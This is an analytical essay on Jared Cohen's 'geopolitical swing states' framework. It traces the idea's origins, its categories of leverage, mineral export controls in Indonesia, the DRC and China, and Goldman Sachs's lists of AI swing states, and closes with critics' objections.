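# Jared Cohen's "geopolitical swing states" and their role in technology and AI

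## What Cohen's 2023 paper argues

Jared Cohen, president of global affairs at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, uses "geopolitical swing state" to mean a relatively stable country that is not a great power but has its own global agenda and the means to pursue it issue by issue. In *The rise of geopolitical swing states*, published in May 2023, he argued that these countries may decide the balance of power between the United States and China. He and the bank have since applied the idea to critical minerals (raw materials such as nickel, cobalt and rare earths, which industry needs and whose supply is fragile) and to the supply chains and data centers behind AI.

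Jared Cohen served on the State Department's Policy Planning Staff from 2006 to 2010, under Condoleezza Rice and Hillary Clinton, according to his official Goldman Sachs profile, *Jared Cohen*. He was later Google's first director of ideas, founded the technology unit Jigsaw at Google's parent company in 2016, and joined Goldman as a partner in 2022. He co-heads the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which advises the bank's clients on geopolitics, technology and markets. The bank opened the Institute in October 2023, five months after the paper, "to capitalize on its clients' hunger for information and opinions", according to CNN's *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world*.

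### Where the phrase comes from

The swing-state metaphor is older than Cohen's paper. Khanna (2008), in *Waving Goodbye to Hegemony*, described "second-world" countries, from Venezuela to Vietnam, as the swing states that would determine which of three superpowers (he counted the European Union as one) came out ahead. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy organization, says it coined the phrase "global swing states" in 2012 with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

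That report had a narrower purpose than Cohen's. In *Global Swing States*, Kliman and Fontaine (2012) picked four countries: Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey. Each had a large and growing economy, a central position in its region and a democratic government, and each wanted to change the international order but not scrap it. The two analysts defined that order as five sets of rules and institutions, covering trade, finance, the seas, nuclear nonproliferation and human rights, and examined the four countries' positions on them. Brazil, for example, had helped to stall global trade talks but had also pledged up to $10 billion to the International Monetary Fund. It was unclear whether each country would help to uphold the rules, free ride on others or get in the way. Kliman and Fontaine advised Washington to focus its diplomatic effort where it would achieve the most, much as a presidential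 campaign spends its money in Michigan rather than California.

Cohen kept the 2012 report's metaphor but changed nearly everything else. He does not require the countries to be democracies, so Saudi Arabia and Vietnam qualify. He focuses on what the countries can gain for themselves rather than on winning their support for a US-backed order. His list is open-ended, and his advice is for companies. The precursor he mentions is the "pivotal states" that the historian Paul Kennedy and his co-authors described in 1996. He quotes Fontaine on NATO but does not mention the 2012 report, though Cohen is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS.

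### From rivalry to bargaining power

Cohen argues that politics now drives trade, after a period in which trade drove politics. Each great power has its own way to put pressure on other countries. The United States uses the dollar and the payment systems built on it to impose sanctions. China exploits other countries' dependence on its role in supply chains, and Russia has used energy to coerce its neighbors. No country or international body can arbitrate.

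Cohen argues that tension between the United States and China will last and probably worsen, and that neither can win a long competition alone, so both must "court or thwart" other countries. A country that holds something scarce can therefore demand something in return for its cooperation, and can do so again on the next issue, perhaps from the other side. In an interview with Preet Bharara on a CAFE podcast, Cohen reduced the idea of a swing state to three properties: relative stability, a global agenda independent of Washington and Beijing, and economic leverage.

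(The electoral metaphor fits this only loosely. Michigan gives all its electoral votes to one candidate. A country can split its vote, and the splitting is what interests Cohen.)

The resulting strategy is multi-alignment, which means keeping working ties with several rival powers at once. Cohen contrasts it with the Cold War, when a country could join the American camp, join the Communist bloc or try to stay out of both, which was called non-alignment. Vietnam today has ties to both sides, as a critical American partner in Southeast Asia whose top trading destination is China. The non-aligned countries also banded together, whereas Cohen told CAFE that he expects swing states to "go it alone" and to act jointly only when a particular issue makes it worthwhile. Kliman and Fontaine likewise did not expect their four countries to form a bloc.

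Multi-alignment overlaps with hedging, a more defensive strategy in which a country avoids full commitment to either rival to limit its losses if one fails or turns hostile. The 2023 paper does not separate the two, but Cohen distinguished the motives in the interview, saying that some swing states would be purely transactional while others would simply try not to get caught in the crossfire. He called Singapore's use of its capital a "survivalist" approach. The difference matters for predicting behavior because a country that sells its cooperation gains from tension, while a country that hedges would mostly prefer less of it.

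The swing states' leverage depends on the rivalry between the United States and China staying somewhere between détente and war. If the two went to war, Cohen writes, other countries' choices would turn "from ones of preferences to ones of survival", and bargaining would stop. He is less direct about the effect of détente, but he says swing states have outsized influence as long as tensions keep getting worse, and he told Bharara that they would find their advantages harder to press if tensions subsided. Cohen thinks these countries know their power may be "fleeting" and are in a hurry to use it.

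### India as the model case

Cohen gave India more space than any other country in the paper and called it the "paradigmatic example". He wrote that it had just become the world's most populous country, with a young population and an economy one-sixth the size of China's. He said that economy could double by 2030 and become the third-largest in the world with the right industrial policies and infrastructure. He also listed weaknesses, including low literacy and the small share of women in paid work.

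The paper's evidence of multi-alignment is mostly about relations with Russia. India was moving closer to the West through the Quad (its security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia) and new technology and defense agreements with Washington. Yet it stayed neutral when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. While Western governments imposed sanctions, India's imports from Russia rose by almost 400 percent, much of that in discounted crude oil. Russia also supplied a significant part of India's weapons. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, complained that Europe treats its own problems as the world's but doesn't treat the world's problems as its own.

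Cohen's explanation, which he gave most clearly to CAFE, is that India could disappoint the United States over Ukraine without losing its support against China. The United States wants a counterweight to China, and no other country in the region has a comparable population.

That account convincingly explains why India had room to maneuver. It is a weaker model for the larger theory, which concerns countries that swing between the United States and China. India was not swinging on China, since by Cohen's own account it had the United States "firmly in its corner". The case shows that a country whose position in the main rivalry is fairly settled can use its value there to gain freedom elsewhere.

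### Four kinds of leverage

Cohen first discussed the idea in *Navigating the new geopolitical and technology landscape*, a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded on March 2, 2023. He described three categories of swing state then, and had added a fourth by May. A country can belong to several categories at once.

The largest group of swing states has **a competitive advantage in a critical part of a supply chain**. Taiwan makes the world's most advanced semiconductors, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, a company central to the chip industry. India has pharmaceuticals and a vast labor force, Brazil has farm goods and other commodities, and Bangladesh has textiles. Morocco holds 70 percent of the world's phosphate reserves, Chile 26 percent of its lithium and Indonesia 22 percent of its nickel. Resources alone are not enough for Cohen, who leaves out the Democratic Republic of the Congo because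 of conflict and corruption, even though it has the largest cobalt deposits. He thinks Guyana, with up to 11 billion barrels of newly found oil, could qualify later if it sets up a sound and open policy for spending the revenue.

**Suitability for production that companies want to move.** As American firms shift suppliers out of China, some look for places near their customers (nearshoring) and others for politically friendly countries (friendshoring). Offshoring, the older practice, means moving production abroad, usually to cut costs. Vietnam is the main example. In 2022 it replaced the United Kingdom as the seventh-largest trading partner of the United States, and Cohen thinks it will gain more if it can train enough engineers and managers. Mexico, Canada and several other countries in the Americas benefit from short transport routes and, in some cases, lower wages. Government money also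 encourages the shift. Cohen says the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate and industry law of 2022, provides credits worth 10 percent of production costs to miners in countries that have free-trade agreements with the United States.

Some swing states have **capital and the will to deploy it abroad for strategic ends**. Cohen mainly means the Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, whose total wealth he expected to rise from $2.7 trillion to $3.5 trillion by 2026. They were building very large projects at home and investing from Latin America to Southeast Asia. Their spending on AI became prominent later. Norway, with 5.4 million people and a sovereign wealth fund of more than $1.4 trillion, and Singapore also belong to this group. Norway uses its fund to press companies on climate. The Gulf states, by contrast, were investing where Western capital was retreating and governments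 had grown wary of Chinese capital, Cohen told CAFE, because assets there were cheap and influence was available.

**A developed economy whose leader has a global vision and pursues it within constraints.** Cohen admitted in the same interview that this category is "a little more of a complicated one". He means countries such as France and Germany, which belong to the European Union but at times depart from its common line. Germany gave up Russian energy and sent arms to Ukraine, and its chancellor was also the first G7 leader to visit Beijing after the pandemic began. France's president argued for European "strategic autonomy". Cohen also includes South Korea and Japan, but he reports that they were drawing closer to each other, which is hard to describe as swinging.

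Saudi Arabia is Cohen's example of a country that fits at least two of his categories, because it has oil, a strategic location and a great deal of money to invest. Cohen interprets China's effort to broker the restart of Saudi-Iranian diplomatic relations in 2023 as an attempt to court the kingdom. He says Beijing recognized that Saudi Arabia would matter more to its ambitions in future. Saudi Arabia is in one way a better example than India, because both superpowers were competing for it and it had close ties with each.

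The first three categories are based on assets that can be measured in tons, dollars or factories, while the fourth depends on the disposition of a country's leaders. The fourth also includes US treaty allies, even though swing states are defined by their independence from Washington.

### Technology and the missing forum

AI had a small part in Cohen's 2023 argument. He called technology "the most interesting new frontier of international cooperation" and expected what he called capability alliances, which countries form around what they can make or do, to become more important. He wrote that the most effective ones would use technology to integrate military capabilities first and economic tools second.

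Cohen found few effective forums for cooperation on technology. The Quad had set up a group on emerging technologies, and the United States and the European Union had a joint council on trade and technology. The Chip 4 group consisted of the United States, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Together with the Netherlands, these countries controlled a large part of the world's semiconductor design and production, but the group had "not yet become a true partnership". There was no overarching forum of like-minded countries for AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and Cohen called for one. He blamed the gap on protectionism and on Washington's difficulty deciding which countries to include.

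The second of those obstacles follows from his own theory. A forum of the like-minded needs members who have chosen a side on technology, and swing states are countries that prefer not to. In the March Goldman Sachs podcast, Cohen said that governments he visited rarely wanted "the China model" or "the US model" and instead wanted a "cocktail" of whatever worked best from each. He concluded that the different systems would need ways to work together, and that nobody was close to a plan for it. The May paper does not connect the proposed forum to swing states' reluctance to choose, so it is unclear whether India or Saudi Arabia would have a seat.

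The paper also does not treat data centers as a source of leverage. When Bharara asked whether generative AI would help the poorer swing states, Cohen said it was too early to know, but he guessed that there would be a move toward smaller, open-source models that depend less on expensive hardware. That guess implied that hosting large amounts of computing power would give a country little bargaining power.

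### How to test the definition

Cohen sets no thresholds for how stable a "relatively stable" country must be, or for how large a market share gives a country leverage. He also does not rank the countries or measure how much they swing. His four categories include more than twenty countries, from Bangladesh to Germany, and it is difficult to name a property that they all share and that, for example, Poland or Thailand lacks. CNAS's *Global Swing States and the New Great Power Competition* (2025), by contrast, covers only six countries and explains each addition. Canada and Taiwan are odd members of Cohen's list if a geopolitical swing state is one that either side could win, as he says of American swing states.

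In the spring of 2023 the German Marshall Fund published a "swing range" for six countries. Its researchers scored how far each country preferred to cooperate with the United States, Europe, China and Russia on security, trade, technology and support for the international order. A score of five meant that a partner was the natural first choice, three that it was one of several desirable options, and zero that cooperation was absent or unwanted. The scores rest on the researchers' judgment and describe only early 2023, but repeating the exercise can show whether a country's preferences have changed, and on which issue.

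Cohen writes that swing states may steady the world, because they follow their interests and are therefore predictable, or may unsettle it by "putting more actors and variables in play". Both are reasonable possibilities, but neither outcome would support his forecast, because it allows for either.

Cohen's causal claim, that rivalry short of war plus a scarce asset produces issue-by-issue bargaining, is easier to test. It would count heavily against the claim if the rivalry worsened for some years without war and most countries with scarce assets still lined up behind one power on trade, technology and defense alike. So would finding that countries with nothing scarce to offer multi-align just as freely, since leverage would then not explain the behavior. Repeated cases in which Washington or Beijing got its way by threatening a swing state, without offering anything in return, would also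 be evidence against it.

Cohen's wording makes it possible to explain away cases that seem to contradict his argument. A country that sided with a great power may have lacked the "will" that the definition requires. If a country gave in to threats, it could have overplayed its hand, a phrase Cohen used with CAFE, and he also said that the great powers would thwart these countries as well as court them. A fair test would require fixing the list of countries and the measure of alignment in advance.

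Much of this looseness makes sense given Cohen's intended readers. He advises multinational companies to use the way swing states handle Washington and Beijing as a reference point for their own conduct, and to look to those states for investment ideas, citing Gulf capital as an example. A company deciding where to build its next factory can use a broad category even if it isn't precisely defined. Goldman Sachs also has a commercial interest in the subject. In the March podcast, Cohen said that talking with Gulf countries about their ambitions "opens the door to a whole new pipeline" of joint work, and his colleague George Lee predicted that geopolitical swing states would be "commercial swing states" too. In a notice attached to the May paper, Goldman states that it is for information only, makes no recommendations and is not a product of the bank's research division, Goldman Sachs Global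 Investment Research. The claim that these countries may decide the balance of power is therefore Cohen's judgment, not a forecast by the bank's analysts.

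## Mineral producers: Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

In his 2023 paper, Cohen wrote that natural resources are "often necessary, but can be insufficient" to make a country a geopolitical swing state. He expected Indonesia to gain from its nickel and Chile from its lithium. But he gave the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), despite its abundant cobalt, "little hope of achieving its full potential" in the medium term because of its conflicts and corruption, and he noted that Chinese firms were well placed to profit there. Indonesia and the DRC are a useful test of his argument because both governments have since restricted supply to raise world prices.

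### Owning ore and controlling its refining

Cohen put more emphasis on processing ore after it is mined in *Resource realism*, published in September 2023, than he had in the swing-states paper four months earlier. Battery makers cannot use raw ore, so refiners typically crush and roast it, then treat it chemically in several stages until the metal is pure enough. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, need a more complex process before they can be made into magnets.

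China refined 68 percent of the world's cobalt, 65 percent of its nickel and 60 percent of its lithium to the grade that electric-car batteries need. It also refined 85 to 90 percent of rare earths and made 92 percent of rare-earth magnets. Data storage devices contain the rare earth dysprosium, and fiber optics contain terbium.

Ore is much more widespread than refining. Known world reserves of cobalt, lithium and nickel all grew between 2013 and 2022, and China's share of known rare-earth deposits fell from half to about a third in a decade. But ore from other countries almost always went to China for processing. That makes refining a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can hold up everyone else.

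Cohen notes that a processing plant is cheaper and quicker to build than a mine. Competing with Chinese plants on cost is harder. Goldman's research division estimated that a lithium plant costing $230 million in China would cost $650 million in Australia. The US Defense Department says China has at times flooded the market with cheap rare earths to discourage rivals. Companies were planning more than 20 rare-earth projects worldwide, and Goldman's researchers expected two or three of them to be working by 2030.

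Cohen concluded that the advantage lies with countries that have large reserves "or, more importantly, dominant positions in processing and manufacturing". By that standard, the reserve figures in his May paper are a poor guide to leverage. How much nickel Indonesia refines and who owns the refineries matter more.

### Indonesia's smelters

Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel in 2014 and again in 2020, so companies that wanted its nickel had to process it there. In 2025 the country mined about 2.6 million of the world's 3.9 million tons, according to *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary. The summary's figures imply that Indonesia has about 44 percent of known reserves, twice the 22 percent that Cohen cited. The OECD puts its share of processing at 43 percent.

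C4ADS (2025), a Washington research group that investigated who owns Indonesia's nickel industry, found that most of the country's refining still makes lower-grade nickel for stainless steel. Furnaces make this grade from one type of Indonesian ore. Plants can treat another type with acid under high pressure and eventually produce battery-grade nickel.

C4ADS examined 19 refineries that made up over 90 percent of Indonesia's nickel refining capacity in 2023. It multiplied each shareholder's stake by the refinery's share of capacity, then traced the shareholders through holding companies. At the second layer of ownership, Chinese companies and shareholders held 61 percent of the capacity and Indonesian ones 13 percent. Among ultimate owners, the Chinese share was more than 75 percent. For example, one refinery belonged mainly to a Singapore company, but the majority shareholder of Jiangsu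 Delong, a Chinese steel company, ultimately controlled it. Jiangsu Delong and another Chinese group, Tsingshan, had considerable stakes in refineries with over 70 percent of capacity.

Indonesia's nickel industry has created jobs, and one industrial park linked to Tsingshan employs more than 80,000 people. The industry also pollutes and relies heavily on coal power. Its processing plants had more than 90 reported deaths between 2015 and 2023.

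Whether Indonesia gained bargaining power depends partly on the price of nickel, which its own expansion helped to drive down. The average price fell from $25,815 a ton in 2022 to about $15,000 in 2025, and Stewart reports a world surplus in every year from 2022. But low prices also weakened Indonesia's competitors. Australian output fell by an estimated 54 percent in 2025 after several companies suspended operations at their mines.

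In 2026 the Indonesian government tried to raise the price of nickel by limiting how much ore miners could dig. In August the miners' association said the national quota would be 260 to 270 million tons, down from 379 million in 2025 (Reuters, *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted*, 2026). By December the association had counted approvals for 372 million tons (Eastmoney, *APNI：2026年印尼镍矿获批配额高达3.72亿湿吨 2027年RKAB或进一步收紧*, 2026). This makes the quota figures hard to interpret, but output fell. Mines produced no more than 230 million tons from January to October, a rate of about 275 million a year, compared with roughly 320 million in 2025. The ministry plans a quota of 225 to 250 million tons for 2027 (Shangbao Indonesia, *印尼拟将2027年镍矿石产量配额 降至2.25亿—2.5亿吨*, 2026).

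Much of the pressure from these limits falls on the smelters' Chinese owners. Because they cannot move their plants, the government has leverage over them that it lacked while it was trying to attract them. It has not always used this leverage. In June 2026 it dropped a plan to take a share of mining profits and eased the quotas, which the industry welcomed, according to *Govt scraps mining profit-sharing plan, relaxes coal and nickel quotas* (Karyza, 2026). But a month later it refused a general increase in the nickel quota. The smelters can also use imported ore, and the miners' association expects Indonesia to import 22 to 25 million tons in 2026.

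Indonesia can thus make nickel scarcer for every buyer, but it cannot easily favor the United States or China over the other, because Chinese firms own most of the plants. American and European carmakers have often entered the industry by working with those firms or buying from them. Indonesia depends on Chinese companies, though this dependence is probably not entirely new. Without the smelters, much of its ore would probably still have gone to Chinese refineries, and Indonesia would have had neither the jobs nor any authority over the plants processing it.

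### Congo's cobalt controls

The DRC acted more abruptly, stopping all cobalt exports in February 2025 to reduce a glut. Eight months later it replaced the ban with quotas that cap exports at 96,600 tons a year, according to *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (Ncube, 2026). The country had been supplying about three-quarters of the world's mined cobalt, which is used in many batteries for phones, laptops and electric cars.

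The DRC exported 61,441 tons of cobalt in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). The price of cobalt hydroxide, its main cobalt export, more than quadrupled to a peak in April 2026, then fell by almost half. On November 30 the government stopped cobalt exports again, with a review due after four months.

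At about 42 percent of the 2024 volume, the DRC needs a price roughly 2.4 times as high to earn the same revenue. The price was more than high enough at the rally's peak, but may not have been by November.

Buyers also have ways to use less cobalt. The cobalt-free share of Chinese-made electric cars rose from 18 percent in 2020 to 60 percent in 2023, according to *Resource realism*. Recycling adds to supply. MiningMX reports that the new ban could also benefit Indonesia, the second-largest cobalt producer.

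The DRC is also trying to move into processing, as Indonesia did. In June 2026, a government order banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates (ore that miners have upgraded but not refined), according to Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026). Cobalt hydroxide is more processed than a concentrate but still needs refining before it can go into a battery.

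### The agreement with Washington

Between the two export bans, in December 2025, the DRC signed a *Strategic Partnership Agreement* with the United States. The DRC must draw up a list of mineral assets and unlicensed exploration areas, called the Strategic Asset Reserve, and give American investors the right of first offer on projects there. These investors have three months to make a proposal and up to six more to negotiate. After that, the DRC can consider other "aligned" investors, who may be Congolese. Every successful proposal must show how the project will help supply the US market. A committee of five officials from each government oversees the process and decides by consensus.

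The first results are modest. A shipment of Congolese copper has reached the American reserve of critical minerals, and the DRC has reformed its taxes and signed a railway concession on the Lobito corridor, a route to the Atlantic. But work on the railway has not begun, and the Inga 3 dam still lacks funding, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The Rio Times' *US and Congo Review Minerals Pact* (2026) reported that US and Congolese officials reviewed the agreement in Paris in November 2026 but published no investment amount or timetable.

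The largest deal under negotiation would give a US-backed consortium 40 percent of two copper and cobalt mines. In *Glencore aims for March milestone in $9bn DRC copper deal*, Peyper (2026) reports that checks on the mines have delayed the deal. The seller is Glencore, a Swiss company, so the sale would increase American ownership without reducing China's.

### Was Cohen wrong about the DRC?

The DRC has moved the world price of cobalt and made Washington compete for its minerals, while China remains its main partner in the sector. That looks much like how a swing state behaves. In June 2026, *America's New Critical Minerals Playbook* (Cohen, 2026) included the DRC and Indonesia among countries that "command meaningful leverage". It did not call the DRC a swing state or return to Cohen's earlier verdict. The two statements can both be true, since a country can have leverage and still fall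 far short of its potential. But in 2023 Cohen gave readers little reason to expect that the DRC would use its cobalt this way within two years.

His reasons for doubt remain. Chinese financing backed 15 of the 17 cobalt-producing mines in 2023, and the American right of first offer does not transfer mines that Chinese companies already hold. In the east, Rwanda-backed M23 rebels and other militias have killed thousands and displaced millions since 2022, according to Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes the agreement. The DRC and Rwanda signed a peace accord in Washington on the same day as the minerals agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Lands Congo-Rwanda Peace Agreement With Impact Unclear* (2025) reported doubt that the accord would end a 30-year conflict.

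The war also helps explain why the DRC made the deal. Public Citizen describes the American approach as "minerals for security". The DRC made the firmer promise, because it "shall grant" Americans the first offer, whereas on security the two governments "shall explore" a further memorandum. The Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, questions whether the United States can achieve the agreement's aims, and notes that the US National Security Strategy of November 2025 gives Africa half a page. Cohen treated instability as an obstacle to using a country's resources, but in the DRC it also gave the government a reason to offer them, on worse terms than a secure country might have accepted.

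### China's export controls

China used its own minerals as leverage in 2025, with faster results than either Indonesia or the DRC. In April, after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths. Within a month, its shipments of rare-earth magnets were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, Cohen writes, and carmakers in the United States, Japan and Europe slowed or stopped production. In October China announced broader rules, under which foreign companies would need Beijing's approval to export magnets that contained even traces of Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology. Semiconductor users faced extra scrutiny.

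Licensing lets Beijing decide which buyers get supplies. The Indonesian and Congolese limits mainly reduce total supply, and both governments have presented them as a way to support prices. China can also exert control further down the supply chain, because other countries' factories depend on its finished magnets and technology. The DRC has no comparable control over its cobalt once a foreign refinery has it.

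China's refineries still need ore. In rare earths, China accounts for 69 percent of mining, 92 percent of refining and 98 percent of magnet manufacturing, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Goldman Sachs flags risk of disruption in supply of rare earths*. But its cobalt refineries depend on the DRC, and the export limits left them short of material. That shortage was easing by September 2026. Shipments had picked up and demand was weak, so bargaining power was moving back to buyers, according to *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese metals-data company SMM.

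China's position can weaken too, but more slowly. After Beijing cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and reduced its reliance on China from 90 percent to 58 percent by 2023. Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that new processing plants can begin to shift trade in three to seven years, while new mines and fully diversified supply networks will probably take five to fifteen (Goldman Sachs, *Heidi E. Crebo-Rediker on Critical Minerals*, 2026).

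## Which countries count, and how commentators responded

AI needs other scarce inputs besides refined minerals, and most of them come from outside China. Seven months after the swing-states paper, Cohen and George Lee, his co-head at the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, drew up a separate list of countries for AI. Goldman Sachs published a longer list in December 2026. Indonesia is not on the 2023 AI list, and most of the countries on both lists are close partners of the United States. Critics of the framework have focused on those close ties.

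### The AI list of December 2023

Cohen and Lee (2023), in *The generative world order*, wrote a year after the release of ChatGPT. They counted two AI superpowers, the United States and China, and thought that everyone had "a few years at most" to influence the technology before standards hardened and changing course became expensive. Geopolitical swing states could use that time if they had at least one of four things:

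- economic or regulatory power over how companies develop and sell technology
- AI technology and talent that set them apart
- world-leading companies that control chokepoints in the AI supply chain
- a clear national AI strategy, with the ability, will and capital to carry it out

Cohen and Lee named eight key countries: the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and India.

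Four of the swing states qualify because of their role in the chip industry. Taiwan made 68 percent of the world's semiconductors and 90 percent of the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and cost $330 million or more each. Japan and South Korea have major chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers.

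The United Kingdom and Israel qualify mainly through talent and young companies. They ranked third and fourth in the world for private AI investment, and Israel, with just over nine million people, attracted $3.2 billion in 2022. Britain also brought 29 governments, including both superpowers, to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. But Google owns DeepMind, the British AI company that Cohen and Lee mention, so a foreign owner may control an important asset, as with Indonesia's smelters.

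The UAE appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, invested more than $10 billion in the field and bought thousands of advanced chips. It also fits the original idea of a swing state better than any other country on the list, since Washington and Beijing were each pressing Emirati companies to cut ties with the other.

India's case is the least concrete. Its share of the world's AI publications rose from 1.3 percent in 2010 to 5.6 percent in 2021, and it had built a digital identity system for more than 1.4 billion people. Yet output per person was $2,610 a year, and many Indians had no internet connection. Cohen and Lee expected India to matter largely because of its size and because other developing countries would follow its approach to technology, neither of which is a chokepoint.

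Cohen and Lee treated the European Union as a bloc, and mostly as a regulator. It has 450 million inhabitants, and its institutions had just agreed on an AI Act that would also apply to companies based elsewhere. Other governments might copy parts of the act. The EU was much weaker at producing AI. In 2022, investors funded 1.9 times as many AI companies in the United States as in the EU and the United Kingdom combined. Cohen and Lee considered France, which was betting on open-source AI companies, the bloc's leading AI power.

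Treating the EU as a bloc makes sense for regulation, because no single member could write rules that bind American companies across a continent. But it complicates the position of the Netherlands, which is on the list in its own right because of ASML. The Dutch government can't bargain with Washington or Beijing by offering lighter AI rules, so its leverage is mostly limited to chipmaking machines.

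Cohen and Lee also expected swing states to form "innovation blocs", either with a superpower or with each other. They discussed a "T-12" of technologically advanced democracies as one option. This partly answers which countries would belong to the technology forum Cohen had called for earlier. Among the eight key countries, India could plausibly join a group of democracies, but the UAE could not.

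### Goldman's "AI swing states" of 2026

In December 2026 Goldman Sachs gave the news outlet Axios a report on "AI swing states", countries that supply something AI needs and that neither superpower can provide alone. The bank argued that AI will be the most expensive build-out in history, and that it requires capital, specialized chips, energy, talent and, eventually, paying customers. Countries that control one of these have a short time in which to turn other people's dependence on them into lasting influence. Zapponini (2026), in *Non solo Cina e Usa*, an article for the Italian news site Formiche, listed the report's four groups:

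- industrial gatekeepers, with chip-making abilities that others cannot easily copy: Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan
- capacity builders, with capital, energy and infrastructure: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Australia
- innovation hubs, with researchers and engineers: the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Israel
- demand creators, whose large markets could affect how companies design and sell AI products: India, Brazil and Indonesia

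The list still includes all eight countries from 2023, along with eight new ones. Cohen and Lee had already mentioned Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Norway as possible AI powers because of their capital and energy expertise. Of the three, only Norway is not among the sixteen.

The four groups roughly match the four capabilities of 2023. Gatekeepers hold chokepoints, hubs have the talent, and capacity builders have the capital that a national strategy needs. Economic and regulatory power changed the most. Its main example in 2023 was the EU and its rulebook, but in 2026 it is India, Brazil and Indonesia and their customers. This gives India a clearer role. Customers are still an odd kind of scarce resource, because their bargaining power depends on how much they can pay, and companies can sell to all three countries at the same time.

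Goldman Sachs attached several warnings to its list, which the Chinese financial site 中财网 summarized in *高盛报告：AI繁荣有望催生新型地缘政治权力玩家* (2026). If funding for AI becomes scarce, countries with sovereign wealth will be able to ask for more. If demand disappoints, the same countries could be left with idle infrastructure that they had subsidized. In Indonesia, the Chinese companies that paid for the smelters cannot easily walk away from them, but when a government pays for a data center itself, it is the government that cannot leave.

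The bank also warned that countries without strategic AI resources or infrastructure could become "AI deserts". High-income countries have 77 percent of the world's data center capacity, and low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent. In 2023 Cohen and Lee thought poorer countries might leapfrog richer ones in adopting AI. The capacity figures do not rule that out, since people can use models that run abroad. But a country that only rents AI from others has no AI resources of its own to withhold from them.

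### How the lists differ

The list of six swing states that many people attribute to Cohen (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey) comes from Cliff Kupchan, chairman of the political-risk firm Eurasia Group. Kupchan published it in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023, a few weeks after Cohen's paper used the same metaphor. Cohen does not put Turkey or South Africa in any of his four categories. CNAS used the same six countries as Kupchan in its June 2025 report, adding Saudi Arabia and South Africa to the four it had named in 2012.

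| Country | Cohen, May 2023 | Cohen and Lee, December 2023 | Goldman Sachs, December 2026 | Kupchan, June 2023 | CNAS, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes: supply chains | Yes | Demand creator | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | Yes: capital | Yes | Capacity builder | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes: supply chains | No | Demand creator | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes: supply chains | Yes | Industrial gatekeeper | No | No |
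| Turkey | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the five countries, only India is on every list. It is also the only country on both Kupchan's list of six and the December 2023 list of eight.

The lists differ because they use different criteria. Kupchan wanted Global South countries that had not fully aligned with either superpower, so he left out rich middle powers such as Germany and Japan, which mostly side with Washington. The Goldman lists are based on assets, so a country that controls a chokepoint qualifies regardless of its alliances. Turkey, by contrast, has bargained with Washington and Moscow for years but doesn't make anything that AI companies would struggle to buy elsewhere.

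Cohen included Indonesia in May 2023 for its nickel, but the 2026 report includes it for its consumers, despite its hold over nickel supply. This may be reasonable, since nickel matters much more for batteries and steel than for chips. But if a country can be a swing state on one list for reasons that are irrelevant to another, appearing on several lists is weak evidence of general influence.

### Press coverage

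Most coverage has repeated the idea without testing it. *For the world's swing countries, all geopolitics is local* (2023), a commentary in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, described the swing countries as either non-aligned or willing to set their own course, which blurs Cohen's distinction between multi-alignment and non-alignment. Three analysts at the forecasting firm Geopolitical Futures discussed the paper in a podcast, *Geopolitical Swing States*, which introduced the subject as countries on the "blurred lines of geopolitics".

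Interviews are weaker evidence of how others received the framework, because Cohen is explaining it himself. He has talked to CAFE, appeared on *Foreign Policy*'s interview program, and joined Lee on the finance podcast Odd Lots for the episode *Goldman's Jared Cohen and George Lee on the Unprecedented Shocks in Geopolitics*. The episode's description gives Japan and India as examples of swing states and presents them as opportunities for investors. Goldman's own podcasts, including the one on which Cohen first discussed the idea, promote the bank and are not evidence of outside opinion.

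The 2026 report has had a similar reception so far. The payments-news site PYMNTS headlined its article *Goldman Sachs Says AI Could Give Small Nations More Influence* (2026), although "small nations" describes Qatar but not India, Brazil or Japan. Zapponini was more skeptical, writing that these countries do not look able to become geopolitical powers today, though he acknowledged that Goldman might prove right.

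He also pointed to trouble in China, where an index of technology shares lost about 40 percent in less than four months. Share prices are a poor measure of what Chinese AI can do, but if China did fall far behind, the swing states would no longer have two superpowers competing for them. Cohen's theory depends on both superpowers having something to offer, which is less certain in AI than in trade.

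### Soliman's objections

Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, has made two more substantial objections. He argues that "swing state" implies a choice between two sides, which is not how many governments see their position, and that countries bound by American security guarantees have little freedom to act independently.

The complaint that "swing states" implies only two sides is a fair criticism of Cohen's metaphor, but less so of his theory. In that theory, swing states act issue by issue, so one of them can buy Russian oil, sell to China and train with the US Navy without ever choosing a camp.

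This defense is harder to make for AI. A report by NBC Los Angeles on Cohen's later work described countries with money to invest in AI as facing a "binary" choice between the United States and China. A government can treat oil and fighter jets as separate issues, but chips, cloud services and models are harder to separate because a supplier of one may set conditions on the others. So a country that is free to choose issue by issue may still have to treat AI as a single issue with two options.

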